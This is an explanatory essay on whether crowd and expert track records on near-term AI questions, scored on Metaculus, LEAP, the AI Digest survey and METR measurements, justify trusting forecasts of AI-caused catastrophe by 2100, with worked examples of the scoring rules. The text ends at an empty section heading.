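# Do short-run AI forecasting records justify trusting long-range doom forecasts?

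## What is being claimed, and how is forecasting skill scored?

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect people's probabilities for future events and score the forecasters once the outcomes are known. Metaculus, one of the best known, has thousands of active users, and AI is among its main subjects. Its questions range from which contest an AI model might win next to whether AI will wipe out humanity. A *doom forecast* is a probability, high or low, given to an AI-caused global catastrophe or to human extinction, usually by 2100. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so readers deciding whom to believe often look at a forecaster's *track record*, which is their scores on questions that have already been resolved.

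Two Metaculus questions show the gap between long-range forecasts and those that can already be scored. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024) had a combined forecast of 2% from 76 forecasters by late October 2025. It closes on 1 January 2100, and the official answer is due six months later. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics?* (qumeric, 2022) concerns the leading programming contest for school students. Its 41 forecasters had a combined date of 28 November 2025. The official answer was 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier, and Metaculus could score everyone who had taken part.

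### The transfer argument

Getting from the olympiad to 2100 takes an argument. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Crowds score well on near-term AI questions.
2. Their scores reflect a general forecasting skill.
3. Doom questions call on the same skill.
4. So the crowds' doom forecasts deserve trust.

The argument requires a great deal of *transfer*, the carrying over of skill from one kind of question to another. One can make the same argument for a single forecaster or for a machine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO, a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the chance of global catastrophe. On 10 September 2026, their median estimate was a 12.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. As a reason to take such estimates seriously, the institute cited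 its forecasting benchmark, on which an AI model had matched superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier, mostly short-range tournaments, in July. The institute cautiously called this result "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be state of the art.

An argument from track records can support either a high or a low estimate of risk. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction than subject experts did, so a sceptic about doom can cite their records. But a commenter under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that several forecasters who had stood out in the blogger Scott Alexander's prediction contests, including the group Samotsvety and Metaculus, put AI risk higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted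 that the sample was tiny. Still, anyone who accepts that short-run skill carries over to long-range forecasts has to accept this for both reassuring and alarming estimates, or explain what differs.

People dispute the premises separately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, disputes the claim that near-term scores are good, finding that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress. Others may doubt that doom questions call on the same skill. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions and asks how that success decays on other kinds. In one discouraging case, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?), and they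 did significantly worse than on plain ones. The result concerns older models and not human forecasters, but it shows that a forecaster can lose accuracy after a fairly small change in the form of the question, even without a longer time horizon.

### How a platform arrives at one number

Metaculus users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution for a question about a quantity or a date. They can revise their forecasts until the question closes. Metaculus publishes a time-weighted median of the individual forecasts, called the community prediction. It has also computed a second aggregate that gives more weight to users with better past scores and makes the result more extreme, because crowds tend to be too cautious.

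Reporting the median rather than the mean matters a lot on doom questions. At an earlier reading, when 44 people had answered, Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. If every forecast counted equally, the upper half must have averaged about 37% or more. clearthis and Caracoa's question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, gave AI until the end of June 2025 to solve a problem from a famous list in mathematics. Its median was also 1.0%, but its mean was only 2.8%. The forecasters nearly agreed on the mathematics question but were deeply split on extinction, so "the crowd says 1%" describes the extinction forecasts poorly.

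Different people also answer different questions. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) drew about 1,700 forecasters, who in November 2025 put the probability of extinction from any cause at 1%, half of what the 76 forecasters gave for AI alone reducing humanity below 5,000. The two events are not quite the same, since 4,000 survivors would count as a reduction below 5,000 but not as extinction, but it would be strange for one careful person to give both estimates. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post about the site's catastrophe questions, warned against reading much into such comparisons because each question has its own set of users.

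Old forecasts also complicate scoring. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that just before the proof arrived in November 2026, the Metaculus crowd still expected one around 2035. He calls it slightly unfair to treat that date as a current prediction, because many users never update their forecasts. The crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still much later than 2026.

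### Scores for yes-or-no questions

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. Write the forecast as a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score on that question is

(*p* − *o*)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better. A 90% forecast earns 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% earns 0.25 regardless of the outcomes, and someone who picks probabilities at random earns about 0.33.

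Squaring the gap may look arbitrary, but it has a useful consequence. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and announces *p*. The score that forecaster should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *strictly proper*.

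The other term, *q*(1 − *q*), comes from the uncertainty of the event, so the forecaster can't control it. For a fair coin it is 0.25, the same score as knowing nothing. Metaculus relied on this to defend its score of 0.207 on 64 AI questions, since even someone who knew the true chance of every event would score worse than that on events with a chance between roughly 30% and 70%. For the same reason, we learn little by comparing Brier scores from question sets of different difficulty.

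It also takes many questions to tell skill from luck. Suppose each event has a true 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's score is better by 0.01 per question on average, but on any single question it is either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse. The average advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions, and few forecasters have answered that many resolved questions about AI.

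The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score, which can never exceed 1. The log score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is now the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. (Some sites flip the sign, so that higher is better.) A 90% forecast scores 0.11 if right and 2.30 if wrong. A wrong forecast scores 4.61 at 99% and infinity at 100%.

The Riemann hypothesis is a real example. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve any of those problems that year. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of 3.0. A forecast of 0.1% would get a Brier score of 0.998, which is only slightly worse, and a log score of 6.9, which is more than twice as bad. The choice of scoring rule can therefore change which forecasters look best, and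 it matters most for rare events.

### Scores for numbers and dates

When the answer is a quantity, Metaculus has used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Any distribution over a quantity contains an answer to many yes-or-no questions at once: will the result be below 10, below 11, below 12? The CRPS is the average Brier score over all those thresholds. If one rescales the question's range to run from 0 to 1, writes *F*(*x*) for the probability that the forecaster gave to a result at or below *x*, and calls the actual result *y*, the score is

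∫₀¹ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*,

where the bracketed term is 1 for thresholds at or above the result and 0 for those below it. A forecaster who puts all the probability on 0.4 when the result is 0.5 scores 0.1, which is just the size of the miss. One who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores 0.083 for that result, slightly better than the confident near miss. The log score for quantities depends only on the probability density at the exact result, so it gives no credit for having been close.

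Users can change their forecasts while a question is open, so Metaculus weights each forecast by how long it stood. If a question stays open for ten days and resolves yes, a user who said 60% for three days and 90% for the other seven gets a score of 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.055.

### Calibration, discrimination and baselines

An average score combines two abilities. *Calibration* is the ability to state probabilities that match how often events happen, so about 20% of the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 20% happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

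Imagine 100 questions, 20 of which resolve yes. Anna knows only this base rate (how often events of this kind happen), so she says 20% every time. Her calibration is perfect, but she cannot tell one case from another, and her Brier score is 0.16. Ben says 80% on 20 of the questions, 16 of which resolve yes, and 5% on the other 80, 4 of which resolve yes. He is also calibrated, and he scores 0.07. Carla sorts the questions exactly as Ben does but says 60% where he says 80% and 40% where he says 5%. Her discrimination equals his, but her poor calibration gives her a score of 0.176, which is worse than Anna's.

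Anna's score also shows why the choice of *baseline* matters. A baseline is a simple rule that a forecaster must beat to show skill, such as "always say 50%", "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". Anna looks impressive against "always say 50%", which earns 0.25, but she shows no skill against the base rate, because the base rate is all she used. Easy questions can similarly make a forecaster's discrimination look impressive. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues note in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that it was easy to see that Pakistan and North Korea were likelier to build nuclear weapons than Ireland or Iceland. They also warn that experts add nothing if each correct alarm comes with many false ones.

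Some scores measure forecasters against each other. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional Metaculus forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, on a scale where 0 means equal performance. The bots scored −0.26, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The remaining gap between the bots and the professionals is far too small to be statistically significant. Because the score is only relative, two equally poor teams would also get 0.

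### Late answers and impossible ones

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between making it and learning the outcome, so forecasts on the same question can have different horizons. A forecast of the olympiad medal made when the question opened in September 2022 had a horizon of more than two years, while one made in January 2025 had a horizon of a few weeks. A time-weighted score combines forecasts from both horizons. For the question about 5,000 survivors, every forecast made so far has a horizon of more than 70 years.

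A long horizon by itself only delays scoring. The Metaculus user Tamay (2018) opened a question on whether the world's population will fall by at least 10% in any five-year period by 2100, from any cause. The community prediction was 35% in August 2025. If such a fall happens, billions of people will still be alive, and some of them could check the forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues have forecasts of nuclear war from 1997 that don't fully resolve until 2097, but the first 25 years can already be scored.

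AIRO's doom forecast also may not be scorable until 2100. The institute's human experts, answering a similar question in May and June 2026, gave a 5% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, compared with the models' 12.3%. If no catastrophe happens, the experts' Brier score will be 0.0025 and the models' 0.015. If one does, the scores will be 0.90 and 0.77. The result would show which group did better on this question, but one outcome would be weak evidence about which had judged the risk well.

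Extinction forecasts are hard to score, however short their range, because nobody would be left to record a yes. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a Metaculus question about the aftermath of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board. In October 2025 its 142 forecasters put the probability at 2%. The question closes on 1 January 2036, which is a manageable wait, but only a no could be recorded as usual. Lowering the bar from extinction to 5,000 survivors hardly helps, since the survivors would probably be too busy staying alive to resolve the question.

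This also breaks the incentive built into the scoring rules. An extinction question can only be scored if the answer was no, so the Brier score is always *p*², and forecasters get the best score by saying 0%. The log score also favours 0%, since nobody would be left to receive its infinite penalty for being wrong. The 2% on Metaculus may still be honest, and few people can care much about their points in 2100. But on these questions, the score gives forecasters no reason to report what they believe.

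## How accurate have forecasters been on near-term AI questions?

Unlike doom forecasts, forecasts about the next year or two of AI can be scored whichever way they turn out, because people will be alive to record the result. By 2021, enough of these questions had resolved on Metaculus for people to start arguing about the results.

### The early Metaculus record

The first review, published in July 2021, covered 64 resolved AI questions, of which 41 were yes-or-no questions, 16 were about quantities and seven were about dates. For each one, the reviewer used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through the question's life, since the answer is often obvious by the last day. The yes-or-no questions had a median horizon of 77 days, and none was longer than a year.

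On those 41 questions the crowd earned a Brier score of 0.203, almost exactly the score to expect if all its probabilities were correct. But the probabilities added up to about 17.5 events, and only 11 happened. If the probabilities were correct and the questions independent, a count of 11 or fewer would come up about 2.5% of the time, so forecasters may have expected AI to move faster than it did. However, the questions weren't independent, because a slow year for AI delays many events at once, and this makes such a shortfall less surprising. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, later described the review's evidence of bias as weak and inconclusive.

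Eleven of the 41 events happened, a base rate of 27%. A forecaster who gave every event a 27% chance would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the crowd. This is a harsh baseline, because nobody knew the base rate in advance.

Forecasters did worse on questions about quantities. About half of the answers should have fallen within the middle 50% of the forecast distributions, but only two of 16 did, both on questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, two or fewer would fall in that range about once in 480 tries. Half of the 16 answers pointed to faster or less safe AI development than the crowd expected and half to slower or safer development, so the crowd was overconfident rather than biased in one direction. Some of the causes had little to do with AI research. Bitcoin mining pushed up the price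 of graphics chips, causing a large error in one forecast, and performance on some tasks barely improved because nobody had tried to improve it.

In March 2023 a critic pointed out that Metaculus's community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, compared with 0.126 across the whole site (lower is better), and concluded that it was close to random on AI. Metaculus replied in May that the figure came from a small subset of its AI questions. On all 64 yes-or-no AI questions that had resolved by then, the community prediction scored 0.207, against 0.25 for always predicting 50%. On 88 questions about quantities, its continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is also better, was 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. Metaculus's weighted aggregate did better on the yes-or-no questions, at 0.182, and slightly worse on quantities,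 at 0.103.

The reply refutes the claim that the crowd was guessing at random, but both baselines are easy to beat. If 30% of the events happened, a forecaster who said 30% every time would score 0.21, about the same as the crowd. An even spread over the allowed range gives values that no informed person expects the same probability as any others.

### Why 64 questions can't settle calibration

Checking calibration means grouping questions by forecast and comparing each group's forecast with how often its events happened. Dividing Metaculus's 64 questions into ten equal groups leaves only six or seven in each. If four out of six events forecast at 70% happen, the crowd looks well calibrated, but four or more would happen 34% of the time even if each event were a coin flip. Estimating that group's true frequency to within ten percentage points, with a margin of two standard errors, would require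 about 84 questions forecast at 70%, more than Metaculus had in total.

Metaculus made the same point with a simulation. Its analysts assumed that the crowd's average probability on each of the 64 questions was exactly right, then drew new outcomes at random many times. This perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus concluded only that the actual score is compatible with both perfect and fairly bad calibration. It also warned that a good record across all its AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one, and that nobody has settled which past questions should count when judging a forecaster.

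### A tournament with prize money

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, with cash prizes and horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously, and the foundation published an analysis of them. The analysis used a log score on which higher is better and a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The AI forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions about quantities on Metaculus. About 70% of the AI forecasts did better than an even spread.

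Both figures look worse than they are. A Metaculus researcher replied that many of the tournament questions closed more than a year before the answers were known, which is unusual for the site. The last forecast on an ordinary question may come days before the answer, so comparing final forecasts favours the site's other questions. The researcher also pointed out that 70% is not as bad as it sounds. Someone who knew the exact odds for the sum of two dice would beat a forecast that gave every total the same probability on only two rolls out of three, because unlikely totals sometimes come up.

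On average, forecasters neither overestimated nor underestimated progress, but only because their errors in different categories cancelled out. They underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that could easily be chance.

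The foundation's analyst doubted that the results showed AI improving quickly on tests while its wider effects lagged, because several of the other measures had little to do with AI progress. One was a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had no graphics chips. Another was the number of new papers in a subfield over about six months, which may depend mostly on conference deadlines.

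The mistakes were often large. When a forecast was too high, the result fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the forecasts had been calibrated, results would have fallen between the 10th percentile and the median four times as often as below the 10th. But accuracy was no worse on questions that resolved about two years after closing than on those that resolved in less than one.

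In an earlier and smaller tournament, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had an average score of 1.766 on 11 questions about quantities, well above the later tournament's 0.701. The forecasters may have been better or the questions easier, and 11 questions are too few to tell which. Most of the later tournament's questions resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so neither tournament is much evidence of how well people forecast the faster progress that followed.

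### The AI Digest survey for 2025

More recently, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its readers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the 421 responses. The respondents were an unusual group, and nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

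OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, so two scores changed sharply. The table gives the later figures in brackets. The last column covers the respondents who also gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer.

| Question | Level when forecast | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
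| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% (72%) | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
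| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | low | 60% chance | yes | – |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological and nuclear risk level to high | medium | 30% chance | yes | – |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | low | 65% chance | yes | – |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | medium | 40% chance | not scored | – |

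The benchmark forecasts were mostly good. Every score rose a lot, and the median respondent was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and not far off on SWE-Bench Verified and OSWorld. Some of the precision was luck. On FrontierMath, the median of those who answered before the o3 announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high. These errors offset each other, so the combined median of 40% almost exactly matched the result. The RE-Bench result came from running Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher.

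Cybench was the only benchmark that forecasters badly mispredicted. Few respondents explained their forecasts, but Epoch AI found two likely causes in the explanations they gave. Some respondents reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so they were forecasting company behavior, which has no trend to extend.

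The ranges also did fairly well on benchmarks, where 70% to 87% of them contained the result. But each row covers a single event, and one surprise makes many ranges miss together, so more than a hundred ranges on one question are much weaker evidence than they look.

The survey's most useful result for judging doom forecasts is that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those with longer timelines, though they tended to predict higher benchmark scores. The longer-timeline group had the better average accuracy score, +0.059 against −0.014 on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, but a gap that size could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

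A year of benchmark results couldn't show which group was right about the longer run, because two people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, whose median date for human-level AI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree in large part about whether benchmarks are a good proxy for progress towards human-level AI, and a benchmark question can't resolve that, however accurately they both answer it.

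### LEAP and the Riemann hypothesis

Most questions in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts and superforecasters, are still open because the survey started in 2025 and its horizons extend to 2040 and beyond. Events have already outpaced some of the forecasts.

LEAP's second wave asked how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, or to give people substantial help in solving one, by three dates: 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 60% for 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute's interview with LEAP co-author Dan Mayland. Mayland's own forecasts for the three dates were 2%, 40% and 80%.

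On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning step by step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

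The proof came much earlier than most forecasters expected, but the LEAP question has not resolved. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. LEAP also requires five specialists to agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, accepts that the proof has passed formal verification and calls the announcement historic. But it says rigorous human understanding is still required, and it defends the slow pace of the process.

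The required two-year wait will distort the scores. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in 2026, but the proof can't count by the end of 2027 because the wait can't have started before the proof existed. Mayland gave 2% for that date because of this rule. Someone who thought AI was hopeless at mathematics could have given the same 2%, and both would earn a nearly perfect Brier score.

The 2030 outcome is harder to predict because the proof would have to appear in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028 and then be recognized promptly. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem with an official solution so far, Mayland counted seven years between publication and the institute's announcement. If the 2030 question resolves yes, the median expert will get a Brier score of 0.63 and Mayland 0.36. If it resolves no because of a delay, the expert will get 0.04 and Mayland, who expected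 more from AI, will get a worse score of 0.16.

It's hard to know how much the experts' 20% reflected doubts about AI and how much it reflected these rules. Mayland thought the rules might explain why others gave lower forecasts. The rules matter less for the 2040 forecast, because a few years' delay would rarely change the answer, but the median expert still gave only 60%. The top quarter of experts came much closer, giving at least 81%.

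Metaculus users weren't obviously better. In November 2025, 230 of them gave a 38% chance of yes on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024) is stricter, requiring that an AI work independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof should disqualify it under the stricter question, so the 2035 forecast could still prove accurate.

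### LEAP and fast-moving benchmarks

LEAP's panel has also underestimated two measures of how well AI can program. One was the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress and that the question will resolve at 33% or higher. Experts and superforecasters in the XPT had also underestimated benchmark progress.

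However, one reader noted that the LiveCodeBench test had only 15 problems, and that four models had solved one each when LEAP asked the question, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the forecast for 2026 was about three problems too low. The forecast was still wrong, but a difference of three problems is weaker evidence of a sudden leap in ability than a move from 14% to 33% suggests.

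The other measure is the *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses to track progress. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

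Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP panellists forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* points out that this put the record within the range of the forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

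The next large update came on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27 hours is a 50% horizon, so it can't be compared directly with the forecast of 3.4 hours, because LEAP had asked about the 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months from the May reading, it would be roughly 14 hours by the end of December, four times the median forecast. The question doesn't resolve until the year is over, but the forecasts would be close only if progress at the 80% level had nearly stopped after May.

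Extending the older trend would also have given too low a forecast. Early in 2026, a METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the doubling rate from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The writer's forecasts from a month before already felt much too conservative.

Some of the error could come from the measurements. METR added longer tasks in November, partly because its old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.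 A forecaster can therefore be right about the pace of progress and still miss the number METR publishes.

### Benchmarks and effects in the world

Forecasters have done best on benchmarks with a published history that they could extend, as in the 2025 survey. But a trend helps only if forecasters follow it and it continues. The Cybench forecasters often didn't follow it, and the growth in METR's time horizons sped up. When benchmark forecasts have missed by a lot, they have usually been too low, both in the Open Philanthropy tournament and in LEAP so far.

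Forecasts about AI's effects in the world have been worse, and they have missed in both directions. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected about half the revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI went on to earn, and about three times the public concern that pollsters found. Respondents underestimated revenue even though they were unusually optimistic about AI progress. One reason was that the survey gave a stale starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, and it grew almost fivefold. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges for revenue contained the result, the worst figure for any question in the survey.

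Epoch AI suspects that people do worse on such questions partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from. Forecasters also have to predict what customers, companies and regulators will do, as well as what AI can do. For example, a LEAP question that resolves in 2027 covers the share of US ride-hailing trips taken in self-driving cars, which was 0.27% in late 2024. The median expert expected 7.3%. Mayland expected 2.2%, reasoning that AI's abilities build up quickly but that physical and regulatory barriers slow their use. The result will show whether experts who underestimated benchmark progress also overestimate the speed of adoption.

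Benchmarks also leave out much of what AI companies would need from a machine researcher. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of METR's harder tests, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Forecasters can build a long record on tasks a computer can mark while learning little about tasks that need judgement.

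The three resolved questions closest to catastrophe were about OpenAI's risk levels. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three events happened. The average Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than always saying 50%. The largest miss was on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Many respondents argued that AI models would struggle to invent a truly new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's rule by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon that would happen. Three questions are too few to call anyone a bad forecaster. They also resolved on a company's assessment of its own products, so they didn't test whether anyone can forecast the harm itself.

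## Does crowd accuracy fall as the forecast horizon lengthens?

Most AI questions that have resolved had horizons of a few years at most, while a doom forecast for 2100 has a horizon of more than 70 years. If accuracy fell at a steady rate as horizons lengthened, researchers could measure the fall over horizons of a few years and use it to estimate the accuracy of forecasts for 2100. People have tried to measure it on forecasting platforms, but their results depend heavily on which forecasts they compare.

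### Early forecasts and long questions

One way to test whether accuracy falls with a longer horizon is to compare early and late forecasts on the same question. Forecasts made in January about whether a bill will pass by December should be worse than those made in November, because forecasters know less in January. The other way is to compare questions that run for a month with questions that run for years. That result is harder to predict, because people ask different things about next month than about the next decade, and the long questions may be easier.

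Mixing these comparisons can reverse the result, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose a one-month question asks whether a parliament will pass a bill. Forecasters start at 50% and reach 60% on the last day, and the bill passes, so their Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16. A three-year question asks whether a country will leave the United Nations. Forecasters start at 20% and end at 10%, and the country stays, so their score improves from 0.04 to 0.01. The early forecasts were worse on both questions. But the three-year forecast scored 0.04, much better than the one-month forecast's 0.25, and across all four forecasts longer horizons tend to go with better scores.

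### What Metaculus and PredictionBook data show

*Range and Forecasting Accuracy* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher niplav, makes both comparisons. It uses about 48,000 data points from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, a more informal site that opened in 2008. The longest horizon was nearly four years on Metaculus and just over ten on PredictionBook, but about half the horizons on each site were shorter than roughly four months.

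With all forecasts pooled, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. A positive correlation means that forecasts with longer horizons were less accurate. On each platform, horizon accounts for only about 0.04% of the variation in scores.

Comparing whole questions gave a similar result. Questions that ran longer had slightly better scores on PredictionBook, with a correlation of −0.05. The correlation on Metaculus was −0.01, which could easily be chance.

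On a given question, earlier forecasts were less accurate. Each extra day of horizon added about 0.003 to the Brier score on Metaculus, and slightly less on PredictionBook questions with at least ten forecasts. This slope can't continue for long, since after about a year it would push the average score above 1, the worst possible. Questions that were open only briefly probably cause much of the steepness, because all of their improvement has to happen within a few days.

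Metaculus later gave niplav its full data, with 228,872 forecasts on 916 questions. The pooled correlation between horizon and Brier score rose to 0.083, with scores about 0.025 worse for each extra year. The average correlation within questions was 0.19. Between questions it was 0.02, which again could easily be due to chance.

In the comments on niplav's study, the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere tried to adjust for question difficulty. He subtracted each question's average Brier score from the score of every forecast on it, so that each forecast was judged against the average for its question. After this adjustment, forecasts with longer horizons were worse on both platforms. The decline was very small but too consistent to be likely by chance.

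niplav, the study's author, reports that some forecasts had negative horizons, meaning they were made after the question's recorded resolution date. Metaculus sometimes backdates a resolution so that nobody profits from forecasting an event already under way. PredictionBook lets any user resolve a question, and the study used the date of the first attempt even if people kept forecasting afterwards. niplav removed the negative horizons, but a wrong date can also distort horizons that are positive.

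An earlier version of the study grouped forecasts by horizon and found a correlation of about −0.2 on Metaculus, which seemed to show that longer-range forecasts were clearly better. Sempere found that the grouping had probably created the effect. In the LessWrong forum's review of its 2020 posts, niplav recommended against honouring the study, partly because it had contained large mistakes and might still contain some. Another commenter pointed out that the 48,000 Metaculus data points were repeated readings of a slow-moving median on only 557 questions, so they held much less information than 48,000 separate forecasts. The later analysis of the full data fixed that problem.

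niplav also tried to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than guesses, defined as the point where a fitted curve reaches a Brier score of 0.24. One type of curve put this at 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. Another put it at 75 days for Metaculus and less than a day for PredictionBook. With the full Metaculus data, the two curves gave about 640 days and 110 days. PredictionBook's users surely aren't guessing at random about next week, so the shape of the curve matters more here than the data. Extending any of these curves to 2100 would tell us very little.

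### Why a long question can be easy to score well on

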